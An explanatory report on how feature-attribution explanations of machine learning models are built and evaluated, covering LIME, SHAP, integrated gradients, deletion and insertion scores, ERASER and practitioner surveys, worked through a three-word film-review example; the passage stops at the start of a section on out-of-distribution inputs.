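# How to evaluate whether feature-attribution explanations of machine learning models are useful

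## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part contributed to the output. The attribution might be a map of the regions in a medical scan that raised a classifier's score for a disease, or a list showing that a credit model counted income in an applicant's favour and missed payments against them. Attributions are among the most popular tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. Judging whether they are useful first requires knowing what the numbers mean, which is difficult because "contribution" is hard to define.

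### Models, features and highlights

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x with features x₁ to x_d and returns a number f(x), the prediction. The features can be the columns of a table, the words of a text or the pixels of an image. If the model has several classes, f(x) is its score for one of them, and each class gets its own explanation. A feature attribution for f(x) is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if the feature lowered it.

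In a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, feature i adds exactly βᵢxᵢ to the sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that using this number as the attribution assumes the alternative to the feature's actual value is zero. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such coefficients, so they need another way to assign a number to each feature. Many methods produce numbers that add up to the model's output, as they do in the linear case. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines an additive attribution as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d, where φ₀ is the model's output for some point of comparison, typically the average output over a dataset or the output for a special input such as an empty text.

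A highlight is a cruder explanation that shows a selected set of features as important, with or without numbers. Researchers in natural language processing call it a rationale. One can make a highlight by keeping only the features with the largest weights in an attribution, or by searching directly for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction high. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for the modern form of the idea, a map of the areas in a particular image that support a particular class.

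### A review with three telling words

A hypothetical classifier receives a film review and returns the probability that the review is negative. In one review, only the words "awful", "terrible" and "slow" affect this probability. Keeping or deleting each of these words gives eight versions of the review, and so eight outputs.

| Words left in the review | P(negative) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| awful | 0.60 |
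| terrible | 0.60 |
| slow | 0.20 |
| awful, terrible | 0.60 |
| awful, slow | 0.85 |
| terrible, slow | 0.85 |
| awful, terrible, slow | 0.90 |

"Awful" and "terrible" are interchangeable. Either one raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, and adding the other then changes nothing. "Slow" has little effect by itself but a considerable effect when combined with other words. The prediction to explain is the 0.90 in the last row.

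### Where the numbers come from

The simplest method is to remove one feature, run the model again and record how much the score drops. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with images, covering portions of an image to find which parts of the scene mattered to the classifier. In the review, deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85, a drop of 0.05. Deleting only "slow" lowers it to 0.60, a drop of 0.30. The three drops sum to 0.40, but the words together raise the score by 0.80, so removal does not give an additive attribution.

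LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the model near one input with a linear model that a person can read. It first divides the input into components that can be present or absent: words for a text, patches of similar pixels for an image. It then generates versions of the input with random components missing, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear model with a limited number of non-zero coefficients to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients are the attribution. They depend on how quickly the weight falls with distance, which the user can set. If all eight versions of the review count equally, the coefficients are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.225 for "awful", "terrible" and "slow". As the weight concentrates on the nearest versions, the coefficients approach the removal numbers, 0.05, 0.05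 and 0.30, and "slow" goes from having the smallest coefficient to having the largest. Some behaviour can't be explained this way at any setting. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which a list of patches can't explain because no patch is responsible.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find what one employee deserves, let the staff arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when that employee comes in, and average the rise over all possible orders of arrival. For a set D of d players and a profit v(S) for each group S, the formula is

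φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S without player i, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With words for employees and P(negative) for profit, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | awful | terrible | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful, terrible, slow | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| awful, slow, terrible | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
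| terrible, awful, slow | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| terrible, slow, awful | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| slow, awful, terrible | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| slow, terrible, awful | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| **average** | **0.292** | **0.292** | **0.217** |

Each row sums to 0.80, the distance from 0.10 to 0.90, and so do the averages. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP, though other researchers had already used Shapley values for explanation. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed definition of a missing feature, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall. The number of combinations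 doubles with every feature and passes a million at twenty features, so in practice programs estimate the values. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators is LIME's regression with a different weighting. For the review, this weighting forces the fitted line through the empty text and the full review and counts the other six versions equally, which gives 0.292, 0.292 and 0.217 again.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges a feature, and one backward pass through a neural network yields it for every feature at once, which makes it cheap for images with many thousands of pixels. (For a text, the program nudges the list of numbers by which the network represents each word, so the table of eight outputs is not enough to work out a gradient for the review.) The weakness is that a function can go flat. Sundararajan, Taly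 and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

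φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate them.

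### Compared with what?

All four families need something to stand for a feature's absence, which this report calls the reference input. A contribution is a difference, so it has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with assigning blame, where we hold a cause responsible for an outcome by imagining the outcome without it. Most models cannot simply leave a feature out. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model needs a figure for income, so the method has to supply a substitute value.

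Methods differ in what they substitute for a feature's value. LIME sets the count of a missing word to zero and paints a missing image patch grey. Integrated gradients usually starts from a black image or, for text, from a row of zeros in place of each word. SHAP averages the model's output over values drawn from data, so its reference is a whole distribution. The plain gradient compares the input only with its immediate neighbours, and it gives a rate of change rather than a contribution. The usual way to turn it into a contribution is to multiply it by the feature's value, which brings back the zero reference that Chen and colleagues found in the linear model.

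The choice of reference can completely change the attributions. Chen and colleagues take a linear model of height, weight and gender and explain its output for a man, with zeros as the reference. If the data code male as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If they code male as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, gender gets −10, even though the model's predictions are the same. Using average values as the reference avoids this problem, but the reference is then a person who is half male and half female. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a simpler example, the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its reference value.

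Replacing one reference point with a distribution still leaves a problem when features are correlated. Drawing the missing values without regard to the features that are present makes the model score combinations that may never occur. Chen and colleagues show that drawing only values that fit the present features gives some credit to features the model does not use, because they are correlated with features it does use. The review has a fairly natural reference, the text with the words deleted, but most applications do not.

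### Two correct answers

Removal ranks "slow" as the most important word in the review, with six times the weight of either of the others, while Shapley values rank it as the least important. Both calculations are correct. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, are each defined by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the results. The two attributions of the review differ only in the last choice. Removal measures how far the score would fall if a single word were taken out. Shapley values divide the rise of 0.80 among the words, giving equal weight to every order in which the words could be added.

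A reader who confuses the two questions will draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the reviewer wants to soften her text by deleting a single word. If she goes by the Shapley values, she will delete "awful", which lowers the score by 0.05, when deleting "slow" would lower it by 0.30. Or suppose a developer wants to know whether the classifier depends on strong words of condemnation. Deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" barely changes the score, so he might conclude that the classifier doesn't depend on such words, yet deleting both lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20. Highlighting two words by Shapley value has the same problem, because the top two, "awful" and "terrible", give a score of 0.60 on their own, while "slow" with either of them gives 0.85.

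Sundararajan and his co-authors found the same kind of disagreement for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values give each feature half. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is fair as mathematics, but hardly anybody who reads an explanation has a preference among axioms. People read explanations to help them do something, and one of the two answers was more useful to the reviewer who could make only one deletion.

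### What "useful" can mean

"Is it useful?" can therefore mean several questions, and researchers have asked at least five. The first two are whether the attribution matches what the model does, called faithfulness, and whether it looks right to people, called plausibility. Researchers often measure faithfulness with scores that don't require human participants. A faithful attribution can still seem implausible. In the review, most readers would accept "awful" and "terrible" but be puzzled by "slow", although the removal numbers describe the classifier as accurately as the Shapley values do. The other three questions are whether people who have seen the explanation can predict the model's output, whether they make better decisions with the model's help, and whether they find its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues had the last two in mind from the start. They describe a doctor who weighs a diagnosis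 of flu by looking at the symptoms behind it, and a medical model that has learned to rely on patient ID numbers, a fault that is hard to spot in the raw predictions but easy to spot in a list of weights.

An attribution that does well on one of these questions won't necessarily do well on the others. One with thousands of non-zero weights may match the model closely but be too complex to help anyone. A tidy highlight may please readers without changing their decisions.

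Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels, based on who takes part and what they do. They also held that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Explanations are useful when the formal problem statement leaves something out, such as a notion of fairness that nobody has managed to write into the objective.

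In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal quantity, such as the number of features in the explanation, and uses it as a proxy for quality. Because this involves no people, it is fast and cheap and needs no approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate for kinds of models or explanations that experiments with people had already validated, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where testing on people would be unethical.

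In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The participants can be laypeople, who are easier to find and cheaper to pay than specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, they also see the output and say what would change it; other versions alter the input and ask what the model will do. For the review, one could show people the weights and ask what happens to the score when "slow" is removed. People shown the removal numbers would already have the answer, while those shown the Shapley values would probably guess too low.

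Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their actual work. For example, doctors might use the explanation while making diagnoses, and the experiment would measure the quality of those diagnoses. The experiment can use only part of the task if that makes it shorter and volunteers easier to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim also set a demanding standard of comparison, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. They consider success in this kind of evaluation strong evidence because it tests what the system was built to do.

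In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the links needed between the three levels as open problems. Researchers did not yet know which formal proxies predict success in which applications, or which simplified tasks preserve what matters in the real ones. To find out, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, and then looking for the factors that make tasks alike, such as the user's available time or expertise. They warned that filling in the table would be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

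## How feature weights became the default explanation and the default test

When Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed their table in 2017, researchers were already starting to explain a model's prediction by assigning weights to its input features. They were also starting to judge these explanations by removing the heavily weighted features and measuring how far the model's output fell. The two practices have different histories and need different evidence. Weights might be the right form for an explanation even if removing features is a poor way to judge them.

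### From regression coefficients to SHAP

Anyone who has fitted a regression has probably looked at the coefficients to see which variables matter most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied this practice to images. It starts from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important that pixel is to the class. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. This kind of saliency map therefore shows regression coefficients that hold near a single image.

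The maps also needed no labels beyond the class of each training image, whereas systems that locate objects usually learn from boxes that people have drawn. The paper's only quantitative test was to locate objects with the maps in a 2013 competition. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did learn from boxes. This result shows that the gradient contains information about where an object is, but it doesn't show whether people who look at the map learn anything about the network.

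LIME kept the local linear model but fitted it to the outputs for altered inputs, so it didn't need gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a short list of weights to suit its readers. They thought machine learning practitioners might understand a small probabilistic network, but laypeople "may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features". Their framework also allowed decision trees and lists of rules, but they left user studies comparing these forms to future work, so their view of what suits laypeople was a supposition.

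Lundberg and Lee then gave additive attributions a theoretical basis with SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce additive attributions, and that only Shapley values have the three properties described earlier. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the regression coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. SHAP therefore includes the old way of reading a regression as a special case. Because the theorem assumes the additive form, it gives a reason to prefer Shapley values to other additive attributions, but not to prefer additive attributions to other kinds of explanation.

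### Why the form spread

LIME and the general version of SHAP work on any model a developer can run. A developer can replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same explanation tool, or use that tool to explain and compare two rival models. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME could also explain classifiers that had not been invented yet. Running times were tolerable too. On a laptop, LIME explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, though one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Both teams put their code online for anyone to use.

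Feature weights also fit on one chart. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a bar for each of the most important words, coloured by the class the word supported, and highlighted the same words in the text. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapted SHAP to models built from decision trees and added the summary plot, which shows the attributions for a whole dataset in a single figure.

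United States lending law requires something much like the top of such a chart. A lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific, so stating only that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the reasons must also accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

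The obvious way to produce a notice from a complex model is to compute an attribution and report the features that counted most against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues examine one such procedure, proposed by a US bank, which ranks possible lists of reasons by their average contribution under a version of the Shapley value. They found that the disclosure setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others unresolved. Attribution methods can disagree, as they did on the film review in the previous section, where removal ranked "slow" first and Shapley values ranked it last. If a credit model behaved like that classifier, the applicant's first principal reason would depend on which method the lender had picked.

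### The first tests with people

The papers that made feature attribution popular included experiments with people. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three, and in each, participants used the explanations to do a task.

In the first, participants chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the raw posts, which contain misleading clues. For instance, the word "Posting", part of the message header, appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The other classifier had learned from a version of the data without many of these clues. The usual accuracy test, on held-out posts from the same newsgroups, favored the first classifier, with 94.0% against 88.6%. But on web pages about the two subjects, the first classifier was much less accurate, with 57.3% against 69.0%.

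The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had no expertise in machine learning. They saw up to six documents, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a cruder procedure that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. A hundred people took part in each setting. Participants chose well with both methods, and somewhat better with LIME. They also chose better when a program picked documents covering many different features than when the documents were random.

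No group worked without explanations, but people who had only the documents and the predictions would probably have had to guess. The success of the cruder procedure is more informative because it suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing which words a classifier used, and less from the particular numbers LIME computes.

The second experiment asked participants to repair the worse classifier. Ten people read explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it once for each person. They then showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people and retrained again. Repeating this step once more produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose after about eleven minutes of human work per final classifier. When the program picked varied documents, participants removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which at least half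 of the participants had selected. The experiment compared two ways of choosing documents but had no group that cleaned the data without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

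| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and no second group simply looked at the photographs again. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time or from the hint that there was something to find. The fault also suited the method, since snow occupies a definite part of a photograph and can be highlighted. Even so, the experiment tested whether the explanation let people discover something true about the model that many of them had missed.

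In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee instead compared the method's attributions with people's own. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The first symptom counted adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. Another 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men whose pay depended on the best quiz score any of them got. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, which gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. In both tasks, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods.

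Two later papers used the same design. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* told 34 people that a fever and a cough together had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most popular answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) asked 33 people to assign credit in four small models and again found that their answers agreed with Shapley values. An older rule of thumb for decision trees differed from the human consensus in several non-linear cases.

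Lundberg and Lee stated the assumption behind these tests: a good explanation should agree with the one given by people who understand the model. The experiments therefore test plausibility. The participants already knew exactly how each model worked, so they couldn't learn anything about it from an attribution, and they didn't use one to predict, decide or repair anything. They were also told to divide a number among features, so their answers can support one division over another but can't show that any division helps people who need to understand a model.

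### Taking people out of the test

Even the LIME paper relied partly on automatic tests. Ribeiro and colleagues first wrote programs that stood in for users. In one test, a program labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy and rejected predictions that seemed, from the explanation, to depend on them. In another, a simulated user chose between two classifiers, and the researchers averaged the results over 800 runs. They then had real people choose between classifiers. By then, other researchers had proposed a way to score an attribution without any users, real or simulated.

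In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues argued that people could judge a heatmap only subjectively and that the field lacked an objective measure. Their measure replaces regions of an image with random pixel values, in order from the region the heatmap ranks highest, and records the classifier's score along the way. It rates a heatmap as better if the score falls faster. They replaced 100 regions per image, about 16% of its area, and repeated this ten times for each of 5,040 images to reduce the effect of chance. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

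The procedure needed no human judges, and it needed no labels because it used whatever class the network predicted. Anyone with enough computing time could therefore repeat the test exactly. Samek and colleagues understood that a heatmap shows which regions the classifier relies on, and that these may not match human intuition. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored better on their measure than gradients and an earlier visualisation technique. On one of the three datasets, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ordering of regions.

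Most later work adopted the version of the test in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). *RISE* introduced an attribution method that covers random parts of an image, runs the model on each result, and gives high weights to pixels that tend to be visible when the model assigns the class a high probability. It also proposed two scores for evaluating heatmaps. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, and a faster fall in the class probability gives a better score. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a faster rise gives a better score. Each score reduces a heatmap to one number, the area under a curve, so researchers can rank any set of methods in a small table.

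Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that human evaluation had until then been the predominant way to assess explanations. They wanted to avoid relying on people, partly to save time and money, but the better reason was that human annotations can penalise a correct explanation. Many researchers scored a saliency map by checking whether it fell inside a box that someone had drawn around the object. If a network recognises a car partly by the road underneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road would score lower, because the box was drawn to mark the car rather than what the network relied on.

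This is a strong argument against using human annotations to measure faithfulness, but a much weaker one against experiments in which people use an explanation. In the husky task, the helpful explanations highlighted snow, which no annotator would have included in a box around a wolf. Participants can reward an explanation for revealing an odd fact about a model if the task depends on knowing that fact. These two kinds of human evaluation were conflated in the case for automatic scores, so a score that replaced the first could easily seem to replace the second.

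Deletion and insertion spread to other kinds of data with small changes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applied them to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, by measuring the change in the detection instead of the class probability. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) used them to rank attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and RISE, on 100 images from each of three datasets, and RISE came first most often. *TimeREISE* (2022) adapted both RISE and the scores to time series and reported the best average results for its own method. RISE and similar methods do well perhaps because they build their maps by hiding parts of the input and watching the output, which is close to what the scores measure.

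In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues gave language research its own standard, the ERASER benchmark. It collected several datasets in which people had already marked the words that justified the right answer, so later researchers did not have to pay for new annotations. It also included two automatic scores for faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI then gathered many automatic scores into free packages, so researchers could test a new method without programming each score themselves.

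Feature attributions suit these scores particularly well. The weights give an order for removing pixels, and plotting the model's output as they are removed gives a curve that can be reduced to a number. A written explanation or a similar example from the training data gives no such order, so deletion can't score it without an extra step. Feature attributions and deletion tests probably helped each other spread, although the dates alone can't prove it.

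Some recent work has gone back to testing explanations with people. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for images, treats deletion and insertion as measures of faithfulness but notes that they don't measure whether people can interpret the result. Its study showed 43 people only the highlighted part of a photograph and asked them to name the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, yet they picked MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. The naming task measures whether the object is still recognisable, so a highlight that correctly showed a classifier's reliance on snow would fail it. Petsiuk and colleagues had raised the same problem about boxes.

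### What practitioners use, and why

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly. The results below cover the other 34, who had applied an explanation method to a finished model. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

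| Answer | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Used concept-based explanations | 29.4% |
| Used counterfactual explanations | 26.5% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |

A concept-based explanation uses broader ideas, such as "stripes", in place of single features. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Feature attribution was used far more than any other form, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques for computing it. Their reasons for choosing a method fit the history. Free code and good documentation mattered to more people than evidence did, and a popular method attracts more users because it is popular.

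Legal requirements seem to have mattered little to this group. Only three of the 34 named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. In a survey of lenders, presumably more would name compliance.

Automatic scores were less common among these users than attributions. About a third (35.3%) had used a quantitative measure to check whether their explanations were correct, while 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge. Four people had run a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected, a sign that the explanations were plausible but not that they were faithful to the model. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding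 the results or explaining them to end users.

In an earlier study, published in 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used explanations. They found that most deployments served the engineers who built the models, who used the explanations for debugging, rather than the people the models affected. The newer survey is not directly comparable, because it asked different questions of a mostly academic group. Machine learning researchers and practitioners were still the most common intended audience, named by 61.8% of respondents, but 50.0% had intended their explanations for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts.

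Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly in reaching their goals, 32.4% said it had helped moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. These answers cover every kind of explanation in the survey, not just feature attribution. Respondents were also judging their own projects, and the survey did not measure what they would have achieved without the explanations. Even with a random sample of 34, most of these figures would be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Seven in ten respondents worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

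## Faithfulness: whether the attribution matches the model

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, though researchers differ on what that covers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) requires an explanation to represent the reasoning process behind a prediction, while Shanklin and colleagues require it to reflect the model's behaviour for a particular input. Two networks can compute the same output for every input in different ways, and a test that only looks at outputs can't tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests avoid this problem by assuming that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process.

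The usual argument for requiring faithfulness is that people treat explanations as evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Shanklin and colleagues add the example of a developer who uses an explanation to find the cause of an error and fixes the wrong thing because the explanation is unfaithful.

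But an explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model less when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance can't measure faithfulness. The example also shows that a faithfulness score can't measure whether an explanation improves users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could do that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

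### Scores that remove features

Most automatic scores remove features and record what happens to the output. Write x∖R for the input without the features in R, and x[R] for the input with only those features left. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of a highlight R as follows, where f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

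comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x∖R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x[R])

A better highlight scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and lower on sufficiency, because those words alone should keep its confidence up. To score an attribution, one first turns it into a highlight by keeping the k words with the largest weights. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the highlights people had marked in the same dataset. They also averaged each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, to avoid depending on a single cut-off.

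The eight outputs for the film review in the first section are enough to compute both scores.

| Highlight | Method that selects it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | removal, top word | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| awful | Shapley values, top word (tied) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| slow, awful | removal, top two (tied) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| awful, terrible | Shapley values, top two | 0.70 | 0.30 |

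With one word, "slow" scores better on comprehensiveness and "awful" scores better on sufficiency. With two words, the two scores still favor different methods, but the order is reversed on each score, so Shapley values do better on comprehensiveness and removal does better on sufficiency.

One-word comprehensiveness is also the same measurement as the removal method, because both delete a word and record the drop in the model's output. The word that removal ranks first therefore has the highest one-word comprehensiveness for every model and every input, so a comparison using this score could never favor Shapley values over removal.

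A milder version of the same problem may affect real comparisons. DeYoung and colleagues scored gradients, LIME and attention weights (the weights some networks use internally to combine words) on seven datasets, using models of that period. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven. On the largest dataset, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, average comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for gradients and 0.081 for random weights. Some of LIME's lead may come from the fact that it works by deleting words, as the metrics do. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and hoped for better metrics than their own. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that scores on both of their metrics can also be deliberately inflated.

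The deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues avoid choosing k by following the whole ranking. If S_k contains the k features with the largest weights, then up to small differences in how one computes the area under a curve,

deletion(φ) = average of f(x∖S_k) over k = 0, …, d

insertion(φ) = average of f(x[S_k]) over k = 0, …, d.

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. For the review, the Shapley order scores 0.51 on deletion and 0.55 on insertion, while the removal order scores 0.55 on deletion and 0.51 on insertion. The Shapley order is better on both, so a researcher who scored the same two attributions on the same eight outputs with deletion curves would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used one-word comprehensiveness.

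The two curves can also conflict. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion favours saliency maps that sharply pick out a small region, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they bring in useful secondary detail early. According to the paper, this explains why RISE does so well on insertion and the paper's own method does so well on deletion.

All of these scores use only the order of the weights. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. Their score draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in the output with the change that the attribution predicts:

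infidelity(φ) = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

A lower score is better. For the review, each word is coded as 1 when it is present, and I is 1 for each deleted word. If every perturbation deletes one word chosen at random, the removal numbers score a perfect 0 and the Shapley values score 0.041. If every perturbation deletes all three words, the output drops by 0.80. The Shapley values predict this drop exactly and score 0, while the removal numbers predict a drop of 0.40 and score 0.16.

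Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation. Once the perturbations are fixed, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a set distance. Max-sensitivity measures stability, and an attribution that never changed would get a perfect score.

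### Inputs the model has never seen

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the classifier's score falls, the hidden pixels may have mattered, or the network may be reacting to the grey. A review cut down to the single word "slow" creates the same ambiguity. Researchers have addressed this problem in three ways.

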